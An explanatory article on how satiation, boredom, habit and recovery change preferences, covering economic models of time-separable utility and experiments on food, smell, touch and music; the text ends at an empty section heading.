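# How satiation and boredom change what a person wants

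## What does it mean for a taste to depend on past experience?

A history-dependent preference is a ranking of options that depends on what a person has already consumed or experienced. Suppose someone who prefers apples to oranges eats an apple every day for a week, and on the eighth day would rather have an orange. Her preference has changed because she has eaten so many apples. She has learned nothing new about fruit, prices are the same, and she doesn't think she was wrong about apples. After a while without them, she will probably prefer them again. Psychologists have studied such changes mostly as changes in enjoyment and economists mostly as changes in choice, and their terms only partly overlap.

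In economics, a preference is a ranking. Given any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them, and these comparisons are consistent, so if she prefers apples to oranges and oranges to pears, she prefers apples to pears. A utility function represents this ranking with numbers, giving preferred options higher numbers. Often only the order of the numbers matters, and any others in the same order would do as well. Economists call such a function ordinal. In a cardinal function, the size of the gaps between the numbers also matters, so we can compare the step from pears to oranges with the step from oranges to apples. Fievet (2021) explains in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that adding up utilities from different dates requires a cardinal function.

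If the woman ranks only fruit, her behaviour looks contradictory, because she puts apples above oranges on the first day and below them on the eighth. *History-dependent Preferences* (Dolgopolov, Karos and Lehrer, 2026) removes the contradiction by having her rank pairs, each made up of an option and a history of past choices. She puts "an orange after a week of apples" above "an apple after a week of apples", and "an apple after a week of bread" above "an orange after a week of bread". These rankings are consistent, and a utility function can assign a number to every pair.

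Dolgopolov and colleagues assume that tastes depend only on the frequency of past choices, meaning the share that went to each option, and not on their order. This keeps the theory manageable, but it fits the fruit case badly. Under this assumption, a week of apples followed by a week of oranges has the same effect as the reverse order, though most people would expect to want the more recent fruit less.

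### Which way the want moves

Satiation is the drop in enjoyment that comes from consuming something repeatedly or recently, and it makes a person want the next unit less. Recovery is the return of enjoyment after time without the thing, and it makes the person want it more again. In *Desire over Time*, Redden (2015) treats the two as halves of a cycle, and so doubts that a strong liking is much like a character trait. On this view, calling someone a chocoholic describes where she is in the cycle today.

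Habituation is a broader term from psychology for the weakening of a person's or animal's response to a repeated stimulus. It lowers the desire for more of a pleasant stimulus and makes an irritating one, such as a ticking clock, easier to bear. Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting to be engaged but not being engaged by what one is doing. It lowers the desire for more of the same and raises the desire for almost anything else, including things the person usually likes less.

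Economists call it habit formation when past consumption of a good makes a person want it more, which is the opposite of satiation. For example, someone who has drunk coffee every morning for a month might want the next cup more than she wanted the first. The same good can have both effects in turn. Dolgopolov and colleagues give the example of a new song, which a listener likes more over the first few plays and tires of after many more.

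Past experience can therefore raise or lower a person's liking for something, though decline seems to be more common. Redden allows that liking may rise as an unfamiliar thing becomes familiar, and that addictive drugs are a special case, but holds that with enough repetition nearly everyone satiates on nearly everything. In *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, Galak and Redden (2018) claim slightly more cautiously that repeated exposure "typically" reduces enjoyment.

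### The assumption that yesterday does not matter

Much of economics has relied on the discounted utility model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937 and which leaves this dependence out. In the model, a person assigns a utility to what she will consume in each period, scales down the later periods at a constant rate, and adds up the results. She prefers the plan with the larger total. The model assumes time-separable utility, meaning that the value of consumption in one period does not depend on consumption in other periods. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) illustrates this with a choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant. Under the model, a person's choice tonight should not depend on whether she ate Italian last night or expects to tomorrow.

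Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, define separability using two plans that differ on certain days and agree on all the others. Separability holds if the person ranks the two plans the same way whatever the shared days contain. Suppose the plans differ only on the eighth day, with an apple in one and an orange in the other. The woman prefers the orange when the shared days are full of apples but not when they are full of bread, so her preferences violate separability.

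The economist Tjalling Koopmans later derived the model from assumptions about preferences. His *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) lists "the absence of intertemporal complementarity", another name for separability, among its postulates. A second postulate, stationarity, bears even more directly on the past. In the version that Bleichrodt and colleagues use, if two plans begin with the same first period, removing that period and moving everything else forward does not change which plan a person prefers. The woman's preference for the orange violates this postulate, because it disappears when her seven days of apples are removed one after another.

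The postulates are easier to accept if the chooser is a social planner ranking the fortunes of successive generations, as in HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, because what one generation ate hardly dulls the appetite of the next. This reasoning doesn't apply to one person's lunches on successive days, since eating a meal today can make that person want it less tomorrow.

Neither Samuelson nor Koopmans offered the assumption as good psychology. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a sum of this kind, and noted that doing so made satisfaction at each instant depend only on consumption at that instant. Fievet argues that Samuelson's main aim was to measure utility, and that the theory of choice over time was a by-product. Frederick and colleagues quote later doubts from both men. In 1952 Samuelson remarked that the wine he drank yesterday and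 will drink tomorrow can be expected to affect how he trades off wine against milk today. Koopmans conceded that he saw no clear reason why goods should complement one another only within a single period.

The model caught on anyway. Frederick and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity and its resemblance to the formula for compound interest, since no body of evidence had shown it to be true. The simplicity is useful because an economist needs only one utility function for a single period and one discount rate. Without separability, she may need a value for every option after every possible history, and the number of histories grows quickly. Choosing between two fruits once a day gives 128 possible weeks and more than a billion possible thirty-day months. If separability holds and the utility function stays the same, she can also predict a person's choice next month from their choice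 today, without knowing what happened in between.

Frederick and colleagues distinguish separability from the assumption that a person's utility function stays the same from one period to the next. If someone wants oranges on Sundays, whatever she has been eating, her utility function changes between periods, but separability still holds. Frederick and colleagues think that effects such as habit formation are best understood as links between periods, not as changes in the function. By the same reasoning, the value of the woman's lunch on the eighth day depends on the seven before it, while her utility function stays the same.

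The model does allow for something like satiation. Economists nearly always assume diminishing marginal utility, where each further unit within a period adds less than the one before, so the second apple at lunch is worth less than the first. This gives a person a reason to spread seven apples over a week instead of eating them all on Monday, and it is compatible with separability because it concerns quantities within one period. But it cannot explain why she would choose an orange on the eighth day. If each day is a period and she eats one apple a day, every apple is the first of its period, and the eighth should be worth as much as the first. According to Frederick and colleagues, one of the model's failures is that people seem to spread out consumption in ways diminishing marginal utility alone cannot explain.

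Diminishing marginal utility differs from satiation, although Redden groups both with habituation because all three involve a weaker response after repeated exposure. The thousandth dollar adds less than the first even if all thousand arrive at once, so its lower value doesn't come from repetition, and waiting does not restore it. Satiation requires exposure and fades with time. But how an economist classifies an effect depends on the length of a period. If someone eats seven apples over a week, an economist who counts in weeks will record a large quantity within one period, while one who counts in days will record an effect that carries over from each day to the next. Longer periods make separability more believable but hide the order and spacing of events within them.

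### Four reasons to switch from apples to oranges

A shopkeeper who sees the woman buy apples for a week and then oranges cannot tell from the purchases why she switched. Her taste may have changed because of what she ate recently, as in the example so far. This kind of change is temporary and involves no mistake, because she expected to like the apples on Monday and she did.

She may instead have learned what she likes. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2018) develops a theory in which people's tastes are fixed from birth, but they discover them only by trying things. One of the three had assumed that celeriac was unpleasant, but liked it when she finally ate some. On their account, her choices changed while her underlying taste stayed the same. If the woman in the shop had never eaten an orange before the eighth day, and now buys little else, this explanation is more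 likely. If so, she will still know that she likes oranges after a month without them.

A person can also stop learning what she likes before she has tried everything. Trying an unfamiliar food means giving up a familiar one, so even a sensible and forward-looking person may leave some foods untried for life. Her choices then become steady, and an observer may think she knows all her own tastes when she has only stopped experimenting.

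A change in circumstances can produce the same purchases. Apples may have doubled in price, or she may have read that this year's crop carries a pesticide. At equal price and quality, she still ranks the two fruits as she always did, and she will return to apples when the price falls or the next crop is clean. Reading about the pesticide is also learning, but she learns about the apples rather than her own tastes. Delaney and colleagues use Braga and Starmer's terms for this distinction, "institutional learning" for learning about objective circumstances and "value learning" for learning about one's own tastes.

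Or her values may have changed for good. Suppose she becomes convinced that the apple growers mistreat their pickers and gives up apples, though she would still enjoy them. She won't go back to them after a month's wait or for a lower price. Acquired tastes are harder to classify. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, mention people who learn to like coffee or chili peppers or who acquire a passion for opera. These tastes can last as long as a moral conviction, yet they often come from repeated consumption, as satiation does.

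Waiting a month, restoring the old price and asking the woman whether she had been mistaken about apples could separate most of these explanations. Learning and lasting change are harder to tell apart. A person who hated chili at twenty and loves it at thirty may have found out what she would have liked all along, or her taste may have changed, and ten years of shopping receipts could look the same either way. Delaney and colleagues get a definite answer by assuming that people have stable underlying tastes. They point out that psychologists' models often leave out such tastes, and without them she had nothing to discover.

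### Wanting, expecting and enjoying

Whether a taste has shifted also depends on what one measures. Kahneman and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an option has in a person's choice, which economists infer from behaviour. Experienced utility is how much the option pleases her when she has it, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. They also define predicted utility as her belief about how much an option will please her.

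Their illustration is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The two toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

The three kinds of utility can change separately for the apple-eater with her memory intact. On the eighth day she may buy another apple, expecting to enjoy it as usual, and find it dull. Her experienced utility has then dropped while the other two have stayed the same. Or she may buy an orange because she expects to be sick of apples, when she would in fact have enjoyed one more. Satiation, as defined above, is a fall in experienced utility. Habit formation is a rise in decision utility, because the person comes to want the good more. Both can therefore happen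 at once, as when a coffee drinker wants each cup more but enjoys it less.

Kahneman and colleagues reject economists' two standard reasons for ignoring experienced utility: that nobody can observe it, and that choices provide all the necessary information anyway, because a rational person who wants pleasure will choose whatever gives her the most. They argue that felt pleasure is no more private than the loudness of a noise or the warmth of a limb, which psychologists routinely measure from people's reports. They also argue that choices reveal what pleases a person only if she remembers and predicts her pleasures well. Predicting is harder when tastes change with consumption. If she eats an apple every day, for example, then on Monday she has to predict how much she will enjoy Sunday's apple after eating six others.

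Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only when someone has already judged, on separate grounds, that experienced utility is a relevant measure of how good an outcome is. They do not claim that pleasure is all that matters. The woman who gives up apples for the pickers' sake has not made a mistake, even if she enjoys her fruit less from then on.

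## How does liking change with repetition, and how fast does it recover?

If someone rates her enjoyment of apples lower after eating several than she did before, she may be tired of apples, or she may be full and less keen on any food. *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man* (Rolls, Rolls and colleagues, 1981) describes an experiment that separates these two explanations.

Researchers suspected from earlier work that the loss of appetite after eating was partly specific to the food eaten. A monkey that had eaten its fill of one food would refuse more of it but still accept others. Some neurons in its hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, also stopped responding to that food but kept responding to others.

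### Eight foods and one lunch

Thirty-two students ate a normal breakfast and came to the laboratory for lunch. Each tasted eight foods, including chicken, roast beef, walnuts, raisins and white bread, without swallowing, and rinsed with water between foods. They rated the taste of each food from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). The experimenters then picked one of the eight foods at random for each student, served more of it than anyone could finish, and told the students to eat until they felt satisfied. The students tasted and rated all eight foods again two minutes and twenty minutes after the meal.

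Two minutes after eating, students rated the food they had eaten an average of 0.97 points lower than before, and the seven other foods 0.27 points lower. At twenty minutes, the drops were 0.83 and 0.26. Researchers call the larger drop for the eaten food "sensory-specific satiety". It appeared for all but one of the eight foods, roast beef, which students still liked after filling up on it. Only four students ate each food, so the beef result may well be due to chance.

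The students seem to have stopped eating at about the time the food stopped being pleasant. Their average rating of it fell from 0.78 before the meal to −0.33 afterwards, a little below neutral. Because very little of a meal can be absorbed in two minutes, the speed of the drop suggests that absorbed food wasn't the main cause.

Rolls and colleagues then tested whether the ratings were related to how much people eat. Another 24 students rated eight foods, ate a lunch of either sausages or cheese on crackers, and rated the foods again. Liking for the lunch food had fallen by 1.06 points, while liking for the other seven had hardly changed. The experimenters then served an unexpected second course. The sixteen students who got the same food again ate 1,394 kilojoules on average, while the eight who got the other food ate 2,937, about twice as much.

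The loss of liking spreads to similar foods. Eating sausages made the students like chicken less. Either lunch tended to make them like sweet foods, such as cookies and bananas, slightly more. According to Redden, later experiments found that satiation carries over to foods with the same flavour, texture, shape or smell. Rolls, Rowe and Rolls (1982), in *How Sensory Properties of Foods Affect Human Feeding Behavior*, found that colour can matter even when the foods taste the same.

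People eat more when a meal is varied, as expected if each food loses its appeal separately. *How flavour and appearance affect human feeding* describes a lunch of four plates of sandwiches served one after another. People ate a third more when each plate had a different filling than when all four had the same one. They also ate more yoghurt when offered three flavours in turn than when offered only one, even if it was their favourite. Redden reports that people ate over 40% more when a four-course meal was varied.

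### Smells and strokes

Smells let researchers study repetition without the fullness that comes from eating. In *Repeated exposure to odors induces affective habituation of perception and sniffing*, Ferdenzi, Poncelet and colleagues (2014) had 26 young adults smell anise and chocolate through a mask, twenty times each in random order. Participants rated the smell each time from 0 (extremely unpleasant) to 100 (extremely pleasant). Because people disagree about both smells, the researchers used each person's first rating to sort them into "likers" and "dislikers".

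The likers' ratings fell by about 0.7 points per presentation, or 13 points over the session. Most of this drop was for chocolate, and the drop for anise alone could have been chance. The dislikers' ratings rose slightly, but this could also have been chance. By the twentieth presentation, the two groups' ratings no longer differed significantly.

Some of this convergence would have happened without any satiation. A person who gives an unusually high first rating, because of a slip or a passing mood, will probably give a lower one next time, and sorting people by their first rating groups such cases together. The researchers also measured sniffing, which this problem does not affect in the same way because they did not use sniffs to form the groups. Only the likers took shorter and smaller sniffs as the session went on, which supports the ratings, but only moderately. On the first presentation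 the likers had sniffed no more than the dislikers, so it is unclear how closely sniffing tracked pleasure in this experiment. The likers also came to find the smells weaker, so they may have enjoyed them less because they seemed fainter, not because they had tired of them.

Pleasure from touch seems to last longer. In *Touch Satiety* (Triscoli, Ackerley and Sailer, 2014), a robot stroked people's forearms with a soft goat-hair brush for about 50 minutes. Every few strokes, they rated its pleasantness from −10 to +10. Twelve people felt three speeds in mixed order, with forty trials of each. Only the middle speed, 3 centimetres a second, became less pleasant, and its rating fell by less than one point. This speed is close to that of a human caress. Another seventeen people felt a single speed throughout, either 3 or 30 centimetres a second, and both speeds became clearly less pleasant. By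 the end, people who had felt only the 3-centimetre speed rated it 5.7 points lower than people who had felt it mixed with the others.

This resembles the effect of variety in a meal, but the amount of repetition may also explain it, because the mixed group had forty trials of the caress and the people who felt only the caress had 120. Even then, the average ratings never became strongly unpleasant, although one woman found the fast brushing intolerable and stopped early.

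Triscoli and colleagues also asked how much people wanted another stroke, which is closer to decision utility than to experienced utility. Wanting fell along with pleasantness, and each closely predicted the other. But people always answered the two questions back to back, so they may have carried their first answer over to the second.

### Does pleasure fade faster than displeasure?

In the smell experiment, people who liked the smell enjoyed it less with repetition, but the displeasure of those who disliked it did not measurably fade. But Ferdenzi and colleagues also describe a 1978 experiment by William Cain and Frank Johnson, in which repetition made a pleasant lemony smell less pleasant and an unpleasant acid less unpleasant.

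There is an evolutionary argument that feelings about bad things should last longer under repetition than feelings about good things, because missing a threat can be fatal and missing a reward usually isn't. *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?* (Yartsev, John and Ayduk, 2025) tested this by showing the same people both pleasant and unpleasant pictures. Few earlier studies had done so, and most of those were small (one had eight participants) and gave mixed results.

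In the first of two experiments, 104 people, mostly students, rated 26 pictures. A computer selected the two that each person felt best about and the two they felt worst about, then showed each one ten times for five seconds at a time. After each showing, people rated how the picture made them feel. The researchers scored the strength of the feeling out of 30, whether it was pleasant or unpleasant. That strength fell by 0.63 points per showing for pleasant pictures and 0.45 for unpleasant ones, or about 5.7 and 4 points from the first showing to the last. In the second experiment, 239 people all saw the same eight pictures, and the falls were 0.37 and 0.25 points per showing.

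Both kinds of feeling faded, and pleasure faded slightly faster. The evidence for this difference is not strong. If there were no difference, gaps at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time in the first experiment and nearly 5% in the second. However, the researchers had registered the prediction in advance for the second experiment, and the gap remained when they accounted for how interested people still were in the task.

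The gap also depended on anxiety. Displeasure faded at about the same rate regardless of anxiety, but pleasure faded faster in people with high anxiety. In people with low anxiety, pleasure and displeasure faded at about the same rate. To test whether anxiety was the cause, Yartsev and colleagues told half the people in the second experiment that they would have to give a speech to experts. The other half expected only to write an essay for a computer to grade, but they became anxious too, so the comparison failed. Anxiety may speed up the loss of pleasure, people who lose pleasure quickly may become anxious, or something else may cause both.

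Saying that pleasure fades faster also requires assuming that a point of pleasure is the same size as a point of displeasure. The experiment doesn't test this assumption, which is the kind that cardinal utility makes about the gaps between numbers. At most, these results support a small difference, possibly only in anxious people.

### An hour, a week or more than three weeks

Recovery is harder to study than decline because researchers have to wait and bring people back, and Redden notes that few studies have done it. The shortest waits have been within a single visit. Hetherington, Rolls and Burley (1989), in *The time course of sensory-specific satiety*, had women eat as much as they wanted of cheese on crackers, tomato soup or orange jelly, and then rate nine foods at 2, 20, 40 and 60 minutes. For all three foods, the largest fall in liking came at two minutes. Over the hour, the women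 regained some of their liking for the taste and texture of cheese on crackers, which they had rated highest to begin with. Redden concludes that liking recovers very little in sixty minutes.

A week can be long enough for people to recover from satiation. In a 2011 experiment by Leonard Epstein and colleagues, summarised by Redden, people ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks and showed no satiation from one week to the next. But when Jeff Galak, Redden and Justin Kruger had people listen to the chorus of their favourite song twenty times, the listeners had recovered little even three weeks later.

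One plate of macaroni a week is a much lighter dose than twenty plays of a chorus, and a heavier dose may take longer to wear off, so these results don't show that people recover faster from food than from music. To separate the effect of dose from the difference between food and music, researchers would have to serve macaroni many times in quick succession and then wait three weeks, or play the chorus once a week.

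Rolls and de Waal (1985), in *Long-Term Sensory-Specific Satiety*, studied how eating the same foods for months affected liking among Ethiopian refugees in a settlement in eastern Sudan, where rations were mostly millet, beans and powdered milk. Twenty-four men had been eating this diet for about six months, and another twenty-four had arrived two days earlier. Each tasted three foods from the regular diet and three comparable foods, such as wheat bread and lentil stew. The newcomers rated the two sets almost identically, at 1.31 and 1.29 on a scale from −2 to +2. The men who had been there for months also rated the other foods at 1.31, but they rated the regular foods at only 0.28.

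Nobody had asked the long-stay men for ratings when they arrived, so this compares different people, not the same people over time. But they liked the other foods as much as the newcomers did, so camp life probably hadn't dulled their pleasure in food generally. Short-term satiation doesn't explain the result either, because both groups had eaten the regular foods for breakfast that day and for the two days before. Outside the test, Rolls and de Waal also saw that refugees often traded rations with local people for smaller amounts of less nutritious food to get a change of taste.

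Repetition reduces liking for some foods more than others. In studies from the 1950s, people who ate from a few rotating menus for 18 or 37 days came to like tinned meats and vegetables less, but their liking for bread, milk and cereals stayed the same. The refugees, however, did tire of the grain pancake and milk in their diet. People may therefore tire of staples less readily than of other foods, but still tire of them when there is little else to eat.

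### When liking holds steady or grows

The mere exposure effect is a rise in liking from repeated contact alone. The psychologist Robert Zajonc gave the standard account in 1968. The effect usually has a different starting point from the declines described above. Dalenberg, Nanetti and colleagues (2014), in *Dealing with Consumer Differences in Liking during Repeated Exposure to Food*, note that studies of food mostly report a rise for new products that people at first find neutral or unpleasant. One explanation is that people are wary of unfamiliar foods and become less so with each harmless taste. This would also explain why people who ate an unfamiliar yoghurt every day for a week came to like it more. Liking has less room to rise for products that people like from the start, such as chocolate, soups and juices, and in several studies it fell.

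If people like a new thing more as it becomes familiar, and like a familiar thing less as it is repeated, their liking for a new thing should rise and then fall. Dolgopolov and colleagues' example of the new song follows this pattern. Most of the experiments described here could not show the whole curve. The chorus came from a song that the listener already loved, so any rise had already happened, and the week of yoghurt may have ended before liking began to fall. Someone who measured liking only during the first few plays would conclude that repetition increases it, while someone who measured only later plays would conclude that repetition reduces it.

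Averages can hide differences between people. If half of a group tires of a drink quickly and the other half does not tire of it at all, the average will show a gentle decline that nobody experienced. Dalenberg and colleagues therefore analysed each person's ratings of each drink separately. Forty-five male students tasted either six or eight drinks a day for six days, including fruit drinks, yoghurt drinks and nutritional supplements for underfed patients, and rated them from 1 to 7. This produced 316 series of ratings, one for each man and drink. The researchers used a statistical method to group similar series, and settled on five groups.

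| Pattern | Estimated starting rating | Change per day | Number of series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady strong dislike | 1.5 | none clear | 26 |
| Mild dislike, growing | 3.6 | −0.12 | 60 |
| Dislike, turning towards liking | 2.8 | +0.34 | 36 |
| Liking, falling | 5.2 | −0.11 | 90 |
| Steady strong liking | 5.9 | none clear | 104 |

Liking fell in slightly under half of the series, stayed about the same in two-fifths and rose in about a tenth. The rise was mostly among drinks that the men disliked at first, as the mere exposure effect would predict. It was also the steepest change in the table, at about 1.7 points over the six days. Liking for the men's favorite drinks showed no clear decline, though six days of small servings is a mild test.

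Dalenberg and colleagues found the same five patterns when they analysed a separate experiment, in which 53 people ate a candy bar, chocolate and two kinds of biscuit over five days. This is some evidence that the patterns are not peculiar to one set of drinks. The number of patterns is less certain, because their methods for choosing it gave answers between four and six, and they chose five partly by looking at the results. They also summarised each group with a straight line, which cannot represent a rise followed by a fall. And since the method sorts series by their ratings, it will group together some that rose or fell by chance, and these will look like a trend.

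Each of these five patterns describes one man's response to one drink, and the same man's drinks typically fell into several of them. In *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline*, Galak and colleagues (2022) looked for patterns that distinguish people and found three: enjoyment stays flat, declines steadily, or drops sharply near the beginning. Someone's profile for one experience helped predict their profile for a different experience, and for the same one on a later occasion. It was also related to whether they chose the experience again and how long they waited to do so. Part of the difference between people was associated with "need for cognition", a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

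This complicates Redden's objection to calling someone a chocoholic. How much a person wants chocolate today may be a passing state, as he says, but how quickly they tire of it may be a fairly stable trait. That trait can't explain everything, because the same man could tire of one drink, keep enjoying another and grow to like a third within the same week.

### What a rating can show

Almost all of these numbers come from people marking a scale, and where they mark it depends partly on what else they have been rating. In the brush experiment, people who felt three speeds rated the caress 4.0 on average, well above the other two. People who felt only the caress rated it −0.7 on average, about the same as the rating from people who felt only fast brushing. Some of that difference is due to satiation, but Triscoli and colleagues think some of it arose because people who felt only one speed had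 nothing to compare it with.

A similar problem affects the lunch experiment. The psychologist Martin Yeomans points to studies in which liking for a food fell further when people had rated several other foods beforehand than when they ate it on its own. If the ratings measured only satiation, the fall should be the same in both cases. Some of the measured fall may instead be due to contrast, because the food on the plate seems duller when the person has just been thinking about seven alternatives.

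Repeated ratings can be misleading. A person who rates the same smell twenty times may guess that the experimenter expects her to get tired of it. Her use of the scale may also drift, so that a 60 late in the session means the same pleasure as a 70 at the start. Ferdenzi and colleagues measured sniffing for this reason, and Yartsev and colleagues recommend adding bodily measures such as the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with arousal.

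Ratings are fairly reliable for judging the direction of a change when the same person rates several things on the same occasion. If she starts giving lower ratings in general, her ratings will fall for all eight foods, so this alone wouldn't explain a drop specific to the food she ate. Judging the direction also doesn't require the points on the scale to be equally far apart, and Rolls and colleagues got the same result from statistical tests based on ranks. Comparing the sizes of changes is much riskier. If ratings fall by one point on a five-point scale for chicken and by 13 points on a hundred-point scale for chocolate odour, we can't tell which pleasure fades more.

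How much people eat later is a separate check on their liking ratings, and the results are mixed. In the 1981 experiment, the students whose liking for a food had fallen most tended to eat the least of it in the second course, with a correlation of 0.68. But this figure combines students who were offered the same food again with students who were offered a different one. The two groups differed in both liking and intake, which would produce a sizeable correlation even if liking and intake were unrelated within each group. Hetherington and colleagues waited the full hour before offering a second course of either cheese on crackers or a chocolate bar. The women ate about as much when it repeated their first course as when it was something new.

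## What causes satiation, and how does boredom differ from it?

In the 1981 lunch experiment, liking dropped within two minutes of the meal, too soon for digestion to be the only cause of satiation. Redden sorts the likely causes into three groups: feedback from the body, changes in perception, and people's thoughts about how much they have already had. Boredom can also make people stop what they are doing, but it has other causes, and they can feel it in a completely new situation.

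### Feedback from the body

In 1971 the physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that the pleasantness of a stimulus depends on what the body needs. In his theory, the body has a target for quantities such as its weight, and internal signals register any departure from it. A stimulus feels pleasant if it would bring the body closer to the target, and less pleasant once the need has passed. Cabanac called such changes in pleasantness "alliesthesia". Redden gives the example of a woman who comes indoors thirsty on a hot day and drinks lemonade. She enjoys the first sip very much because she needs it, and her enjoyment drops as her thirst goes away.

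For food, the brain would need some signal that the body has had enough. One candidate Redden mentions is the hormone leptin, which makes the brain's reward areas less responsive. He estimates that feedback from food takes perhaps 15 to 30 minutes to begin. Such feedback could explain why someone loses interest in food towards the end of a long meal, but it is too slow to explain a drop in interest after two minutes.

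This explanation is also too general, because people who feel full will still salivate over a new food. If a full stomach were the whole cause, a large main course should spoil dessert as much as it spoils a second helping. Redden also cites evidence that satiation depends little on a food's calories or nutrients. In one experiment, people ate spaghetti bolognese on five occasions, and their liking fell more for a low-calorie version than for the regular one. If energy caused the decline, liking should have fallen more for the regular version. Cabanac's theory might still explain the result, because a low-calorie dish does less for a hungry body and people may gradually learn to find it less rewarding, but that would be different from tiring of it.

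The lunch ratings give a rough upper limit on how much a general cause such as fullness could contribute. If fullness lowers liking for all foods equally, it can explain no more than the small drop for the foods that students did not eat, which was a little over a quarter of the drop for the food they ate. It explains even less about why people tire of songs, smells and brush strokes, which involve no eating.

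### Getting used to a taste

Redden describes two ways perception could lower enjoyment. In adaptation, recent experience shifts the standard by which a person senses how strong something is. After several sips, the lemonade tastes less sweet to her, and so would any other sweet drink. In habituation, she responds less because she pays less attention. The lemonade may taste as sweet as before if she thinks about it, but she is now listening to the people in the room. Both processes begin during the experience, so they could easily produce a drop in enjoyment within two minutes.

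Two features help researchers recognise habituation. One is spontaneous recovery, in which the response returns after time without the stimulus, as liking often does. The other is dishabituation, in which the response to a familiar stimulus returns after the person encounters a different one. For example, a diner who has tired of her main course shows dishabituation if a spoonful of dessert makes her want more of the main course. Perking up at the sight of dessert doesn't count, because she is responding to the dessert itself.

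Redden describes an experiment in which people's liking for a food fell less when researchers briefly interrupted the meal to have them sample another food. Fullness doesn't easily explain this, because the extra food could only have made them fuller. But the interruption was also a pause, so some of the benefit may have come from the time away rather than the other food.

If habituation depends on attention, distraction should slow it down. In one experiment, people's salivation in response to pizza fell less while they did a hard memory task than while they did an easy one. In another, people who played a computer game while eating snack cakes lost less of their desire to eat. However, distracted people probably also remember less of what they ate, and Redden uses the same experiments as evidence that memory matters. The experiments show that attention makes a difference, but not whether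 it does so through habituation or memory.

According to Richard Thompson and William Spencer's classic 1966 account of habituation, responses to strong stimuli habituate more slowly than responses to weak ones. Yet Redden cites evidence that people tire more quickly of foods with a strong sweet or savoury taste. So either satiation involves more than habituation, or habituation works differently for pleasure.

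### Rats and the taste of lemon

Rats can't rate their enjoyment, but researchers can control what they eat and measure how hard they work for more. Panayi and Killcross (2022), in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, trained 32 rats to press one lever for a lemon-flavoured sugar solution and another for a peppermint-flavoured starch solution. They then let each rat drink as much as it wanted of one liquid for an hour before returning it to the levers. The levers no longer delivered anything, so the rats' pressing had to depend on what they had already learned and what they wanted now.

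Two other teams, Lingawi and colleagues and Sommer and colleagues, had used the same kind of feeding and found that rats pressed less for the reward they had just eaten than for a different one. This roughly parallels the finding that students ate half as much when their second course was the same as their first. A general loss of hunger would have reduced pressing on both levers, so it doesn't explain the difference.

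The rats may press less because they value lemon less, or because they have habituated to its taste and smell. Panayi and Killcross used sounds to try to distinguish these explanations. The rats had learned that one sound accompanied the lemon liquid and another the peppermint liquid. Rats trained this way usually press the lemon lever more when they hear the lemon sound, even though they have never heard it while pressing. The standard explanation is that the sound reminds the rat of lemon, which prompts it to press.

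This boost does not seem to depend on how much the rat wants the reward. Earlier researchers had given rats an aversion to the taste of a reward, and the sound paired with it still made them press more for it. Making the rats less hungry did not remove the boost either. So if an hour of drinking lemon removes the boost, the reason is probably not that the lemon has lost value.

Panayi and Killcross found that after rats drank one liquid, the sound for that liquid no longer made them favour its lever, while the sound for the other liquid still worked. They conclude that the rats had habituated to the liquid's sensory properties, so its sound activated their memory of it less easily. This supports the idea that consuming something can dull the response to its taste and smell as well as reduce its value.

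The evidence is not settled, because Lingawi et al. and Sommer et al. reported that the boost survived this kind of feeding. Panayi and Killcross object that those tests offered both levers at once, so pressing one more could mean pressing the other less. In their second experiment they offered one lever at a time, and the boost still disappeared. This is a good reply, but each of their experiments used only sixteen rats.

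### Thinking about how much one has had

Redden also ran experiments in which people's enjoyment differed even though their bodies and senses received the same things. In one, everyone ate the same assortment of jellybeans, but some saw labels that named each flavour, such as cherry or lemon, while others saw only "jellybean". People who saw the flavour names satiated more slowly. So did people who viewed nature photographs with specific labels, such as "bird" or "desert", instead of "animal" or "nature".

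Redden proposes that specific labels make an experience seem less repetitive. Eating a sixth jellybean seems more repetitive than eating a second cherry one. But the labels may also have directed people's attention to differences in flavour. If so, they affected enjoyment by changing perception, and the experiment doesn't show that people were thinking about how much they had eaten.

Another experiment changed people's sense of past exposure more directly. Everyone looked at the same beach photograph for five minutes and then marked on a scale how much they had seen it. The researchers chose the ends of the scale so that the same amount of viewing looked high to some people and low to others. People who had marked a high position enjoyed the photograph less when they saw it again. In a related experiment, a rigged online clock made people think less time had passed since they last consumed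 something, which also increased their satiation. Some of these effects may come from people trying to be consistent, since someone who has just reported seeing a photograph unusually often may feel she should be tired of it.

Memory may also explain why listeners in the chorus experiment had recovered so little after three weeks. Redden reports that listeners enjoyed the song as much as ever if the researchers first asked them to recall other artists they had heard in the meantime. The other listeners had presumably heard plenty of other music too, but it did not help them unless they thought about it. This suggests that time away restores enjoyment partly by changing what a person remembers when she returns.

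People satiate faster when they closely monitor how much they consume. In one experiment, people who counted their swallows while eating lost enjoyment faster than those who did not. In another, people who had trouble recalling the last few times they ate their favourite food were less satiated, apparently because they inferred that they had not eaten it much.

In 1998 Paul Rozin and colleagues reported that patients with severe amnesia would eat another meal after finishing one. Redden cites this as evidence that memory contributes to satiation. The finding shows that a full stomach isn't always enough to stop someone eating, but it is weaker evidence about enjoyment. Most people refuse a second lunch partly because they know they have had the first. A patient who lacks that knowledge may accept the second lunch and still enjoy it less.

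Redden thinks all three kinds of cause usually operate together, in proportions that change over time. Perception probably causes most of the satiation during the first few bites of a restaurant meal, and feedback from the body contributes more as the meal goes on. A week later, when the diner considers ordering the same dish, her memory of it matters most. If he is right, two people who have eaten the same meals may want different things today because they remember those meals differently.

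### Eating in the imagination

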